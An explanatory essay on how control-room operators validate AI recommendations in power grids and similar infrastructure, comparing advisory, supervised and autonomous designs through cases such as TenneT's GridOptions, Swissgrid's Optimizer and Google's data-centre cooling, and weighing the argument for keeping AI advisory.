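# Human validation of AI recommendations in operational control, and manual backup for emergencies

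## How operational control works and where AI advice enters it

Operational control means running a physical system minute by minute by reading its state and changing its settings so that it keeps working. Power grids, railways, air traffic, chemical plants and water networks all depend on it. Automatic equipment has made most of the routine adjustments for decades. People in control rooms monitor that equipment and make the decisions that haven't been automated.

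Some control rooms now have AI tools alongside their other displays. Such a tool typically produces a *recommendation*, a proposed action that has no effect until someone or something carries it out. An operator has to judge whether the recommendation is sound, sometimes within minutes, and has to be able to run the system without the tool when it fails.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares railways, air traffic and electricity and finds that the decisions are much alike but their impacts differ by sector. An example from the power grid is therefore a fairly good guide to how decisions in a railway control centre are structured, but a weaker guide to the damage a bad decision does there.

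### The control loop

Control works as a loop of six steps: measure, estimate the state, predict, choose an action, act, and check the result. On a power grid, instruments in the substations measure currents, voltages and the positions of switches. The readings are never complete, and missing or erroneous data can be common in real grids (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*). So software estimates the state of the whole network by looking for the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. Prediction combines that estimate with forecasts of demand, wind and sun to work out what each line will carry over the coming hours. If the prediction shows a problem on a line, someone chooses a remedy and carries it out, and the next round of measurements shows whether the grid responded as expected.

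These loops run at very different speeds. A governor corrects a turbine's speed continuously with no person involved, while a control-room operator may spend an hour on one pass through the loop. AI advice mostly enters the slower loop, at the steps of predicting and choosing. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes the aim as real-time recommendations that help operators decide faster at critical moments.

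Those two steps have traditionally involved a lot of manual work. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), operators had forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps, mostly searched for remedies by hand using their experience, and confirmed their choice in a simulation tool before acting.

An operator can apply a *corrective* action after a problem appears, but must take a *preventive* one beforehand because it needs time to work. Switching a line is quick, whereas starting up a generator can take hours. Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who sees two forecast problems at 7:00. The first could occur around 9:00, and three corrective actions are available. The second could occur around 8:30, and its only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must start within a couple of minutes, without waiting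 for better information. At 8:00 a new simulation shows that the first problem has disappeared, so waiting was the best response to it. Anyone who checks an AI recommendation faces the same trade-off, because waiting to check it provides better information but leaves fewer actions available.

### Who does what in a control room

For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators in a control room of TenneT, the transmission system operator that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Regular operators each look after a region, coordinating maintenance, carrying out switching and dealing with simple overloads. Senior operators oversee the whole grid and take over when a problem is complex or critical. Both cycle through monitoring, assessing, planning and executing. Koster watched only two half-shifts in one room, so the details may well differ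 elsewhere.

The operators make the final decision and start the switching themselves, but their authority over others depends on the declared state of the grid. In the normal state, they monitor the grid and postpone any maintenance that would cause congestion they could not resolve. In the alert state, they can ask power producers to reduce output and can arrange paid buy-outs if producers refuse. In an emergency or a blackout, they can give producers orders without anyone's consent. A recommendation to reduce a plant's output is therefore carried out as a request in the alert state and as an order in an emergency or a blackout, and a tool that does not account for this will wrongly estimate how quickly its advice can take effect.

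Operators have some information that never reaches the software. Before a routine switching action, they coordinate with staff on site because the operation can endanger maintenance workers nearby. A network model that includes the switch normally does not record whether anyone is near it.

### From field devices to business networks

Engineers call the equipment and software in this loop *operational technology* (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The Purdue model, a common way to describe an industrial site, arranges these systems in levels, from sensors at the bottom to the company's office network at the top.

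In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries used the model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table below condenses their table.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and switches | Supplying data to train models; identifying significant deviations |
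| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA (software that gathers readings and sends commands) and operators' screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
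| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Improving workflows, including with language models and AI agents; analysing OT and IT data for threats |

Recommendations to operators appear at level 3, although CISA describes them as part of "local supervisory systems", its name for level 2. A grid control room spans both levels. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is sharper, because advice makes sense only where somebody has time to consider it. At level 1, a model inside a local controller is part of the control process and works too fast for a person to approve each output.

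CISA also observes that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) already proposes using a language model below level 4, for decision support in a transmission control room. The model would coordinate the other software, including a simulated copy of the grid.

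How a recommendation travels from the AI to the equipment matters as much as the level. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. With such a design, the advice reaches a switch only if a person relays it or someone has built a separate channel for it. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found that existing tools for optimising the layout of a grid were not integrated with SCADA or with the software that operators use to manage energy flows. An operator who accepts such a tool's plan presumably has to re-enter it in another system, which provides a second look at each step but also a chance to mistype it.

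### Limits, checks and ways of taking over

An *operating limit* is a value that the system must not exceed, such as the maximum current on a line. How much leeway operators have depends on the equipment. Koster notes that overhead lines allow slightly more than buried cables because they cool better. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state. A power grid has no safe state that operators can easily reach, since switching it off causes the harm they are there to prevent, and an aircraft in flight has none until it lands.

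With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are on the phone about another problem, the action does not happen in the first arrangement but does in the second. Neither default is safe in itself. If a line is about to overload, for example, a remedy gives no protection while it waits for approval.

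*Validation* here means checking one recommendation before it takes effect. Engineers also use the word for testing a model before deployment, and CISA uses it both ways in one document, asking staff to validate AI outputs and owners to validate AI models. *Model testing* is the clearer name for checking the model as a whole. It measures how often a model was right over many past or simulated cases, but an operator can't tell from that whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

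An *override* is a person's act of rejecting, changing or stopping what the automation proposes or does. A *fallback* is the simpler automatic controller or procedure that takes over when nobody should rely on the AI. *Manual backup* is the wider set of people, equipment, information and procedures needed to run the system without the AI and, if necessary, without its usual computers. CISA asks owners for mechanisms that revert "to traditional automation or manual", and these two options have different requirements. A conventional controller still needs working sensors and often a network. A crew sent to a substation can work without the network, but it has to know which switch to turn, and someone has to have kept the drawings.

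### A line at 107% of its limit

Suppose it is 17:00 in a transmission control room. An AI tool forecasts that a line will reach 107% of its limit at 18:00 and recommends changing how the lines at a substation are connected. The substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines attach, and the tool recommends opening the coupler, the switch that links them. Power divides among the available paths according to their impedance (their resistance to alternating current), so splitting the substation in the right place moves part of the load from the line at risk of overload to its neighbours.

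The operator's screen shows the line, the time, the proposed switching, the predicted loading afterwards (92%) and a confidence figure.

To interpret the 107%, the operator needs to know whether it is an *N-0* or an *N-1* figure. An N-0 figure describes the grid with all its components working. An N-1 figure describes the grid after the loss of one component, which planners normally require it to survive. If two identical parallel lines each carry 53.5% of their limit and one fails, the other has to carry both loads, or 107% of its limit. Before the failure, each line has an N-0 loading of 53.5% and an N-1 loading of 107%, and neither is overloaded. Koster reports that operators sometimes accept N-1 loadings of 100 to 120% for a time, knowing that a particular failure could then cause an overload. The operator's 107%, however, is an N-0 figure, so the line would carry 7% more than its limit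 with every component in service. An operator who mistook it for an N-1 figure might reasonably accept it.

The operator can also consult other sources. Live measurements show whether the loading is already rising as the forecast implies. The control room's own simulator can calculate the flows with the coupler open, including the N-1 cases. The outage schedule lists equipment that is out for maintenance, and a colleague may know that a large producer has just changed its plans. The operator also has other remedies, and could ask producers to shift their output, which costs money and takes time to arrange, or wait for a newer forecast. The hour until 18:00 is the *time budget*, the time left before harm, in which the operator has to notice, diagnose, decide and act.

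The advice can be wrong in several ways, some much more harmful than others. If the forecast is too high and no overload is coming, opening the coupler adds some wear to the switch and divides the grid unnecessarily, but the operator can close it again. A correct forecast with a bad remedy is more dangerous. Suppose the tool's model still includes a neighbouring line that a crew took out of service at noon. Opening the coupler then pushes power onto the remaining paths, and one of them may exceed its limit. Protective equipment can disconnect an overloaded line, which shifts its load to others, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that such a sequence can end in a large blackout. If the tool misses a coming overload altogether, the operator has no recommendation to validate.

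### Forecasts, ranked options and single instructions

The tool in the example delivers a forecast and an instruction together, but these kinds of output leave different amounts of work to the person.

A *forecast* predicts what will happen but doesn't recommend a response. The operator has to check what the number measures, how old it is, whether the data behind it were complete, and whether it matches the live trend. These checks can be laborious. The operators Koster observed often found that forecasts did not match real-time conditions and updated too slowly, and they compensated with manual checks and a lot of backtracking.

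*Ranked options* set several possible actions side by side. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a TenneT tool of this type that searches possible layouts of nine substations for the following day. It compares switching plans by how much switching they require and how heavily they load the lines, both with all components working and after a failure. The search uses a fast approximation of the physics, and the operators' existing simulator then recalculates the selected plans in full before anyone sees them. The interface marks the switches that nobody can operate remotely. The operator makes the final choice and may know things that were not available to the software when it ran.

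The operator still has to check the forecast and grid model behind such a list. All the plans rely on the same two, so an error in either affects every row, and comparing the rows will not reveal it. The operator also has to consider what the ranking leaves out. The tool's first version, for instance, did not include voltage among its objectives, and Koster points out that a layout change that relieves an overload may disturb the voltage in the region. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) presents a method for models that are inaccurate and lack some of the operators' preferences. It generates deliberately different layouts, so that at least one may suit what the operator knows. However, Viebahn and colleagues found that new plans every day could overload operators, who must understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before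 using it, and the first deployment offered a fixed shortlist instead.

A *single instruction*, such as "open the coupler", takes the least time to read but leaves the most to check. The operator has to verify the forecast behind it, the predicted effect of the action and the feasibility of the switching, and think of alternatives that the screen does not show. Tjhay and colleagues describe a workable version in which the recommendation arrives with its predicted effect and a confidence figure, and the dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation, or use a simulator to look for a different action. The confidence figure is of limited help, since it can be high for a wrong recommendation if the model has the wrong lines in service.

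*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes designs in which a language model interprets the request and a separate numerical solver does the calculation. It argues that operators need to see the assumptions and the steps of the computation as well as the result. In the example, the operator would want to know whether the 92% came from a power-flow calculation or only from the language model's text.

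## Advice, supervised automation and autonomous action

The tool in the 107% example proposes opening the coupler and leaves the rest to the operator. With a little more engineering, the same software could open the coupler once the operator clicks "accept", open it at 17:30 unless the operator objects, or open it and record the action in a log. The forecast and the calculation would be the same in each case. "Decision support" and "autonomous" are the two ends of this range, and many real systems fall between them.

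### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known attempt to divide the range comes from underwater robotics, in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and listed ten levels of sharing a task between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases these levels and applies each to the overload forecast for 18:00.

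| Level | Division of work | The 107% line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The operator finds the problem and the remedy; the computer only transmits the switching command |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The screen lists layouts that would relieve the line |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The list marks "open the coupler" as the best choice |
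| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The screen shows only "open the coupler" |
| 5 | The computer carries out its selection if the person approves | The operator clicks "accept" and the software opens the coupler |
| 6 | The computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action | The software will open the coupler at 17:30 unless someone stops it |
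| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The coupler opens and a message appears |
| 8 | The computer reports only if the person asks | The operator learns of the switching by opening the log |
| 9 | The computer determines whether to report | A message appears only if the software rates the event as important |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The operator may never learn that there was a forecast overload |

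Even level 1 is not manual operation in the emergency sense, because the command still goes through the computer.

A single number for the whole job doesn't show that some parts are more automated than others. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the example, instruments gather most of the information automatically, but the operator still has to phone the substation to learn where the maintenance crew is. Software does nearly all the analysis and makes the forecast without human help. It also does most of the choosing if it shows a single instruction, and less if it shows several options. A person carries out the action by doing all the switching.

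Splitting the job this way helps to locate errors. Suppose again that the tool's network model still includes a neighbouring line that a crew took out of service at noon. That error enters when the software gathers information, so an operator who reviews only the choice of action will see a remedy that follows correctly from the wrong data. Having a person review the choice doesn't by itself protect against mistakes at earlier stages.

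Neither scheme is a proven guide to how well people will perform. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match practice. The levels and stages are useful for specifying who does what, but they are not a sound basis for choosing level 5 over level 6 in the expectation of better human performance.

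### Consent, veto and the length of the window

Level 5 requires consent, which puts a human in the loop. Level 6 allows a veto, which puts the human on the loop.

How much control a veto gives depends on how long the operator has to use it. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person has "plenty of time" to stop the action. The 2000 paper's restatement of the scale allows only a restricted time at level 6, which removes the condition that made that level a form of human control.

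Suppose the operator needs two minutes to notice the message, six to run the simulator and phone the substation, and two to decide. A half-hour window leaves time for all of this and for an interruption. With a 60-second window, the operator can still stop the action but has no time to check whether stopping it is right. The only workable policies are then to stop every action, which amounts to switching the tool off, or to let every action through, which amounts to autonomy.

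Some rough arithmetic shows how the protection shrinks. Let *e* be the share of the tool's proposed actions that are wrong, *c* the share that the operator manages to check within the window, and *d* the share of wrong actions that a completed check catches. The share of proposals that are wrong and go ahead anyway is then

*e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

As an invented example, suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and an operator catches 80% of the errors in the proposals they check. If the veto window is long enough to check 90% of the proposals, wrong actions fall from 2% to 0.56%. If it is long enough to check only 10%, they fall to 1.84%, which is hardly better than having no veto. The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in checked and unchecked proposals. On a real grid, the hours with the most unusual conditions are probably also the busiest, so a short window may well do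 worse than this.

A late objection still has some value if the action is easy to reverse. For example, the operator can close the coupler again. But reconnecting customers doesn't undo the hours they spent without power.

Requiring consent leaves the operator equally short of time. An operator with one minute to approve an action can check no more than one with a minute to veto it, and will either approve it unchecked or approve it too late. One option is to use the operator's judgement earlier. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that their decisions depended heavily on available time and forecast uncertainty.

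In one proposed response to a sudden outage that leaves part of the grid badly overloaded, the operator first limits the search for remedies, for example to one region and to less than five minutes of computing. The software then looks for remedies that would keep the grid secure even if another component failed, and the operator picks one. There is less to check at the end because the operator already knows what the remedy should achieve and which part of the grid it can affect. When there is more time, the operator would instead adopt a set of staggered plans, and the software would keep recalculating them with new forecasts and raise an alert when conditions move outside a plan's limits. These are designs for a future interface, and nobody has yet shown that they work in a live emergency.

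### GridOptions: several remedies and a human choice

TenneT's GridOptions, which searches for better substation layouts, is close to purely advisory. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which people make all the decisions and do all the switching. The tool gives operators evidence for and against a range of plans, rather than a single proposal to accept or reject.

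Viebahn and colleagues produce that range by combining their fast screening of layouts with quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good plans that differ in kind. An ordinary optimiser might return five near-copies of the same plan, and an operator who knew of one reason to reject that plan would have to reject all five.

The plans represent different trade-offs. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms*, which presents related research on data from TenneT's grid, scores each 24-hour plan on four quantities: the highest line loading after the loss of one component, the topological depth (roughly, how far the layout departs from the standard one), the number of switching actions, and the time the grid spends away from its standard layout. The method then finds the *Pareto front*, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one quantity without doing worse on another. Suppose, as an invented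 example with two of the quantities, that plan A lowers the highest loading to 92% with one switching action, plan B lowers it to 85% with four, and plan C lowers it to 94% with three. Plan C is worse than plan A on both quantities, so it drops out. The operator then has to judge whether lowering the loading by a further seven percentage points is worth three more switching actions.

The 2025 evaluation recorded three operators using the tool and divided the interaction into 20 steps. An operator selects the day and the version of the data, looks at the default plan, finds the congested hours, and opens a detailed table to see which components are overloaded and by how much. The operator then calls up the tool's alternatives, studies them in the same way, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate. The operator has therefore examined the problem before seeing any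 remedy, unlike someone who is simply told to open the coupler. The operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they knew the switching by heart.

All eight senior operators who use the tool completed a separate walkthrough of 11 tasks, four without help. They rated their trust at about 69 out of 100. The three recorded operators rated the tool's usability at about 92 and its workload at zero. These results are good evidence that operators can use the tool, but not that they would notice a bad plan, because the test contained no bad plans.

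The operators also choose only among the plans that the software's objectives let through, and in the first version those objectives left out voltage.

NESO found similar software partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, and judged the technology to be at an early stage.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer: automatic activation under supervision

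Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has gone much further with a different task. Generation must match consumption to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When the two differ, Swissgrid calls on *control energy*, an increase or reduction in power that providers have offered in advance. Someone has to predict how large the imbalance will be and activate the right amount in the cheapest market.

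*Artificial intelligence in grid operations* (Steiner) describes how Swissgrid's Optimizer began as an advisory tool. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use, and the project team then connected the recommendations directly to the operating processes. The automatic version went into operation between January and May 2025. It forecasts the need for control energy, selects the most economical offers and activates them by itself. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check and categorise the results.

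That puts the Optimizer at about level 7 or 8, depending on whether the software reports each activation or the operator has to look it up. Software now does most of the work in all four stages, and people supervise from outside the cycle. The task is narrow, however. The Optimizer chooses among energy offers and does not reconfigure the network. A slightly wrong choice costs money or leaves an imbalance for the next activation to correct, but a large activation in the wrong direction would make the imbalance worse.

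Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for savings or mistaken activations. The article does establish that a transmission operator lets AI act on a live grid without approving each action. Unexpectedly, the push towards automation came from low use of the AI's advice, and Steiner mentions no level of accuracy that the recommendations first had to reach.

### Google's data-centre cooling, 2016 to 2018

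Google had made the same move several years earlier, for much the same reason. In 2016 DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in data centres. Its engineers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict *power usage effectiveness*, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two further sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. In a live test, the system reduced cooling energy by 40%.

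At that stage operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

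In the 2018 version, a model in the cloud received a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and selected those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checked the instructions and carried them out.

Google added eight safeguards to this cycle. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the remaining actions against limits set by operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits. While the AI was in control, the system continuously monitored the safety limits and maintained constant communication between the cloud and the plant. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules could take over, and operators could override the AI or leave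 AI control at any time. The local check is probably the strongest of the eight against a faulty model because it works even when the model has high confidence in a wrong action, but it can only catch dangers for which someone has written a limit.

Google also kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. The 40% reported in 2016 came from a test at one data centre, while the 30% is an average over several and uses a different measure, so subtracting one from the other does not give the savings lost to caution.

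Writers sometimes describe this system as reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from the rewards its actions bring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, and Gamble and Gao's description fits ordinary predictive control just as well. The evidence is firmer for later work at two outside facilities, where *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments.

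### What PJM and ERCOT say about AI on the grid

PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, describes a modest role for AI. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that PJM is not talking about "autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. Khan suggests using AI for tasks such as planning outages, improving forecasts, checking how well power plants follow instructions, assessing the condition of transformers and training operators. PJM already uses an AI tool, HyperQ, outside the control room to review applications to connect new power plants.

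In its 2025 white paper, ERCOT likewise puts most of its current machine learning at the stage of analysis. Two tools forecast how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both update every hour, with forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps and for a day or a week ahead in hourly steps. Staff see the results in a web-based tool for analysing problems in the market. The white paper suggests that language models could in future recommend emergency measures to operators, such as disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid.

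The white paper also predicts that "AI-driven automation" will improve real-time control, which could mean more than advice, but it doesn't specify which actions the software would take. Google's design would be hard for ERCOT to copy because ERCOT has to follow North American grid security standards, which it notes may need new definitions before critical systems can run in the cloud.

Both grids already use automation, and conventional software has calculated the output of power plants every few minutes for years. PJM's position is therefore narrower than a commitment to keep a person behind every action on the grid. Khan is declining to let AI take over the discretion the operator still has.

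### Cases that blur the boundary

An AI forecast can act on the grid through other software, even though forecasts seem to be the most harmless kind of AI output. ERCOT's real-time dispatch program sets prices and the output of generators from a large set of inputs. ERCOT found that most of its pricing anomalies came from errors in those inputs, and that some could go undetected for more than six months. The checks in use were conventional rules, so this isn't evidence about AI errors, but it does show that a wrong number can affect prices once it feeds an automatic process. If an AI forecast of demand went straight into the dispatch program, it would change what power plants do without anyone approving the change. An inventory of AI tools that listed it under "forecasting" would not show this effect.

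A 100% acceptance rate doesn't show whether operators are still checking the advice. If a control room carries out all 400 recommendations it receives, the operators may have checked each one and found the tool right every time, or they may have stopped checking after the first 50. In the second case, the room has in effect moved from level 4 to level 7 without anyone deciding to. To tell the two cases apart, managers would need to know what the operators looked at before accepting, or to include some wrong recommendations in an exercise. A usage target makes the problem worse because it gives people a reason to accept doubtful advice. Swissgrid's team, for example, wanted the Optimizer's usage rate to be as high as possible before automating it. An operator who only relays commands provides very little protection, and adds delay and the risk of a typing error.

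An autonomous controller with narrow limits can leave people with more control than that. Google's operators did not approve each new setting, but people had decided in advance which settings the controller could choose, so in a sense they had approved all of them at once. Whether that is enough depends on what the limits restrict. In its account of the later cooling experiments, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes limits on actions, which a controller can be designed never to exceed, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict.

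The designers of a power grid controller can guarantee that it will operate only one coupler, at most twice a day, but they cannot guarantee in the same way that every line will stay within its limit afterwards, because that depends on the network model. If the model still includes a line that has gone out of service, the controller may make a permitted move and overload another line. A small set of allowed actions is therefore reassuring only if engineers have worked out the worst that each action could do in any plausible grid state, including states that the model gets wrong.

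Engineers who have done that work have real control over an autonomous system, but only while its limits stay where they set them. Gamble and Gao expected to widen Google's limits as the technology matured. Anyone who widens a limit approves many future actions at once, most of which nobody will review individually.

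## The case for keeping AI in an advisory role

People who want AI to stay advisory think that nobody yet knows enough to approve most control-room decisions in advance, and that an operator who looks at each proposed action will stop some of the bad ones. Written out in full, their argument needs six premises:

1. Nobody can yet assure how the model will behave in rare conditions.
2. Some of its errors would do harm that nobody can undo.
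3. The operator has relevant information that the model lacks.
4. The operator has time to review the recommendation.
5. The review catches enough errors to be worth its cost.
6. Someone must be answerable for what happens.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the model should recommend and a person should decide.

The premises about assurance and irreversible harm are reasons not to let the model act alone, but they support keeping it out of the control room as much as they support an advisory role. Justifying an advisory role also requires showing that a person's review improves the outcome, which is why the argument needs the premises about information, time and catching errors. Those three are empirical and can hold in one control room but not in another. Assurance and irreversibility are also matters of fact, but engineers settle them more by testing and analysis than by watching operators.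 Answerability is a moral and legal claim, so measurement can't settle it.

### Assurance in rare conditions

Assuring a model's behaviour means having good evidence in advance that it will stay within acceptable bounds. A model might handle an unprecedented storm well, but its behaviour would not have been assured if nobody had grounds to expect that beforehand.

Testing provides less evidence of an AI tool's reliability than one might expect from the number of tests. If a tool gives *n* correct recommendations in a row on independent cases, an engineer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A run of 3,000 correct recommendations therefore supports an error rate below 0.1%, and only for conditions like those in the run. If one kind of ice storm hits a grid once every five years, twenty years of records contain only about four examples of it, even if they also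 contain millions of ordinary readings.

CISA says that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands. CISA also considers it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's reasoning are good enough for operational technology.

Simulating a thousand ice storms helps, but the simulator contains its builders' assumptions about how lines and generators behave in ice, and those may be the assumptions that fail. Limits outside the model, like those on Google's cooling system, probably help more, because if every action they permit is tolerable, nobody has to show that the model itself is reliable. The premise is therefore strongest for tools that can reconfigure a whole network, because a permitted action can still do serious harm there.

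Nobody can assure how an AI tool or an operator will behave in a once-in-a-career blackout. Uncertainty about the tool therefore favours human review only if the tool and the operator tend to go wrong on different occasions. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of unusual cases. If the operator independently approves 10% of those wrong recommendations, a wrong action goes ahead in 1% of unusual cases. If the operator relies on the same out-of-date network model as the tool, the figure could be close to 10%.

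### Harm, information and time

Whether an error is irreversible depends more on the action and the state of the grid than on the tool, and waiting too long for approval can also do irreversible harm. Irreversibility is therefore best used to decide which actions need human consent. The case for requiring consent is much stronger for disconnecting a town than for buying slightly too much control energy, as Swissgrid's Optimizer might.

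The premise that operators have information the model lacks is plainly true today, since a network model normally doesn't record where maintenance crews are standing. But ordinary engineering can weaken this premise more easily than the others, because once someone identifies a missing piece of information, a developer can usually try to add it to the model. The operator's remaining advantage would be information that nobody has thought to record, or that a colleague gave over the phone two minutes ago. The model may also take in thousands of readings that no operator could look at.

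An operator's knowledge also depends on the work they do. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI outputs affect operations. An operator who has spent a year routinely accepting the model's recommendations may know less about the state of the grid than one who searched for remedies by hand, and so may have little to add to the model's advice.

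An hour is enough to check the coupler recommendation, but not ten such recommendations arriving together, so the premise about time depends on how many reviews one person can do as well as how long each takes. A controller that runs every five minutes, like Google's, can issue 288 sets of instructions a day. An operator could hardly check them all properly and still do other work.

### Whether review is worth its cost

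The argument depends most on the premise that human review catches enough errors to make up for the good recommendations that operators will reject or approve too late.

Let *e* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let *k* be the share of wrong ones that review stops. Let *r* be the share of good recommendations that review spoils through rejection or delay. If a wrong action does harm *L* and a good one brings benefit *B*, review is worthwhile when

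*e* × *k* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *B*.

The hypothetical tool described earlier is wrong 2% of the time, and its operator stops 72% of those errors. If review also spoils 5% of the good recommendations, it is worthwhile only when a wrong action does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a good one does good. That is easily true of an action that could start a cascade, but not of an unnecessary switching operation. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included the operator's wages and attention.

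Measuring *k* takes experiments in which some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong, because nobody can work it out from the design of the interface. Without a figure for *k*, a company that calls its AI safe because an operator approves everything is only assuming that the approval makes it safe.

### Protection that acts in a tenth of a second

One objection to requiring human approval for AI is that power grids already rely on equipment that acts without it. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the short circuit and a circuit breaker disconnects the line, typically within about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to read the alarm. According to this objection, engineers who accept such equipment have no principled reason to insist on human approval for AI.

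The objection refutes the claim that a person must approve every important action. It weakens the six-premise argument much less, because the premise about time is false for short circuits, so the argument never applied to them. Relays also meet the requirement for assurance far better than a neural network does. A basic overcurrent relay trips when the current stays above a set value for a set time. Engineers can state in advance exactly which measurements will trip it and test it across its whole range.

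Relays can still fail. During the North American blackout of August 2003, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio although the line had no short circuit. Heavy current and low voltage together matched the relay's setting for a distant fault, and the blackout spread rapidly afterwards. The relay was conventional automation without machine learning, yet it failed in a rare condition that its settings did not allow for. Assurance for AI also covers only a limited set of conditions. But engineers could find the relay setting responsible and look for it on other lines. A trained network usually has no single setting to find, and engineers would have to test it again after retraining it.

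When nobody has time to review an action, AI can't act as an adviser, so the choice is between conventional automation and AI that acts by itself. The premise about assurance then favours conventional automation, at least until someone can show that the AI stays within bounds.

### More capable models

A more capable model weakens every premise that depends on the model's lack of skill. It makes fewer errors, and it may read the maintenance log and notice that a crew has taken a neighbouring line out of service. Suppose the error rate in the calculation above falls from 2% to 0.1% while the operator performs as before. Review is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 69 times as much harm as a good one does good, up from 3.4 times. For routine decisions with modest stakes, review is no longer worthwhile once the model is good enough.

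The 0.1% error rate doesn't by itself show that the model should control everything, because it is an average over mostly ordinary days. The error rate in a rare storm might be many times higher. The remaining errors also become harder to measure as the model improves. By the rule above, showing that an error rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 correct recommendations in a row, and the result again applies only to the conditions sampled.

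Capable AI could also help supply the missing assurance, for instance by searching a simulator for grid states in which a controller fails, or by proving that a controller obeys a certain limit. A proof about a mathematical model of the grid would still depend on the real grid matching that model, but it would be much better evidence than a good track record. If such methods mature, the premise about assurance could become false for some controllers. Anyone who defends the advisory role by arguing that AI is unreliable should therefore say whether they mean low average skill or a lack of evidence about rare conditions, since the two call for different remedies.

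### Answerability and the moral crumple zone

CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the prevention of physical harm, and few people would disagree. But it doesn't follow that the operator on shift must be the person responsible, or that being responsible requires approving each action. The engineers who chose a controller's limits can answer for them, and so can the executive who put the controller into service.

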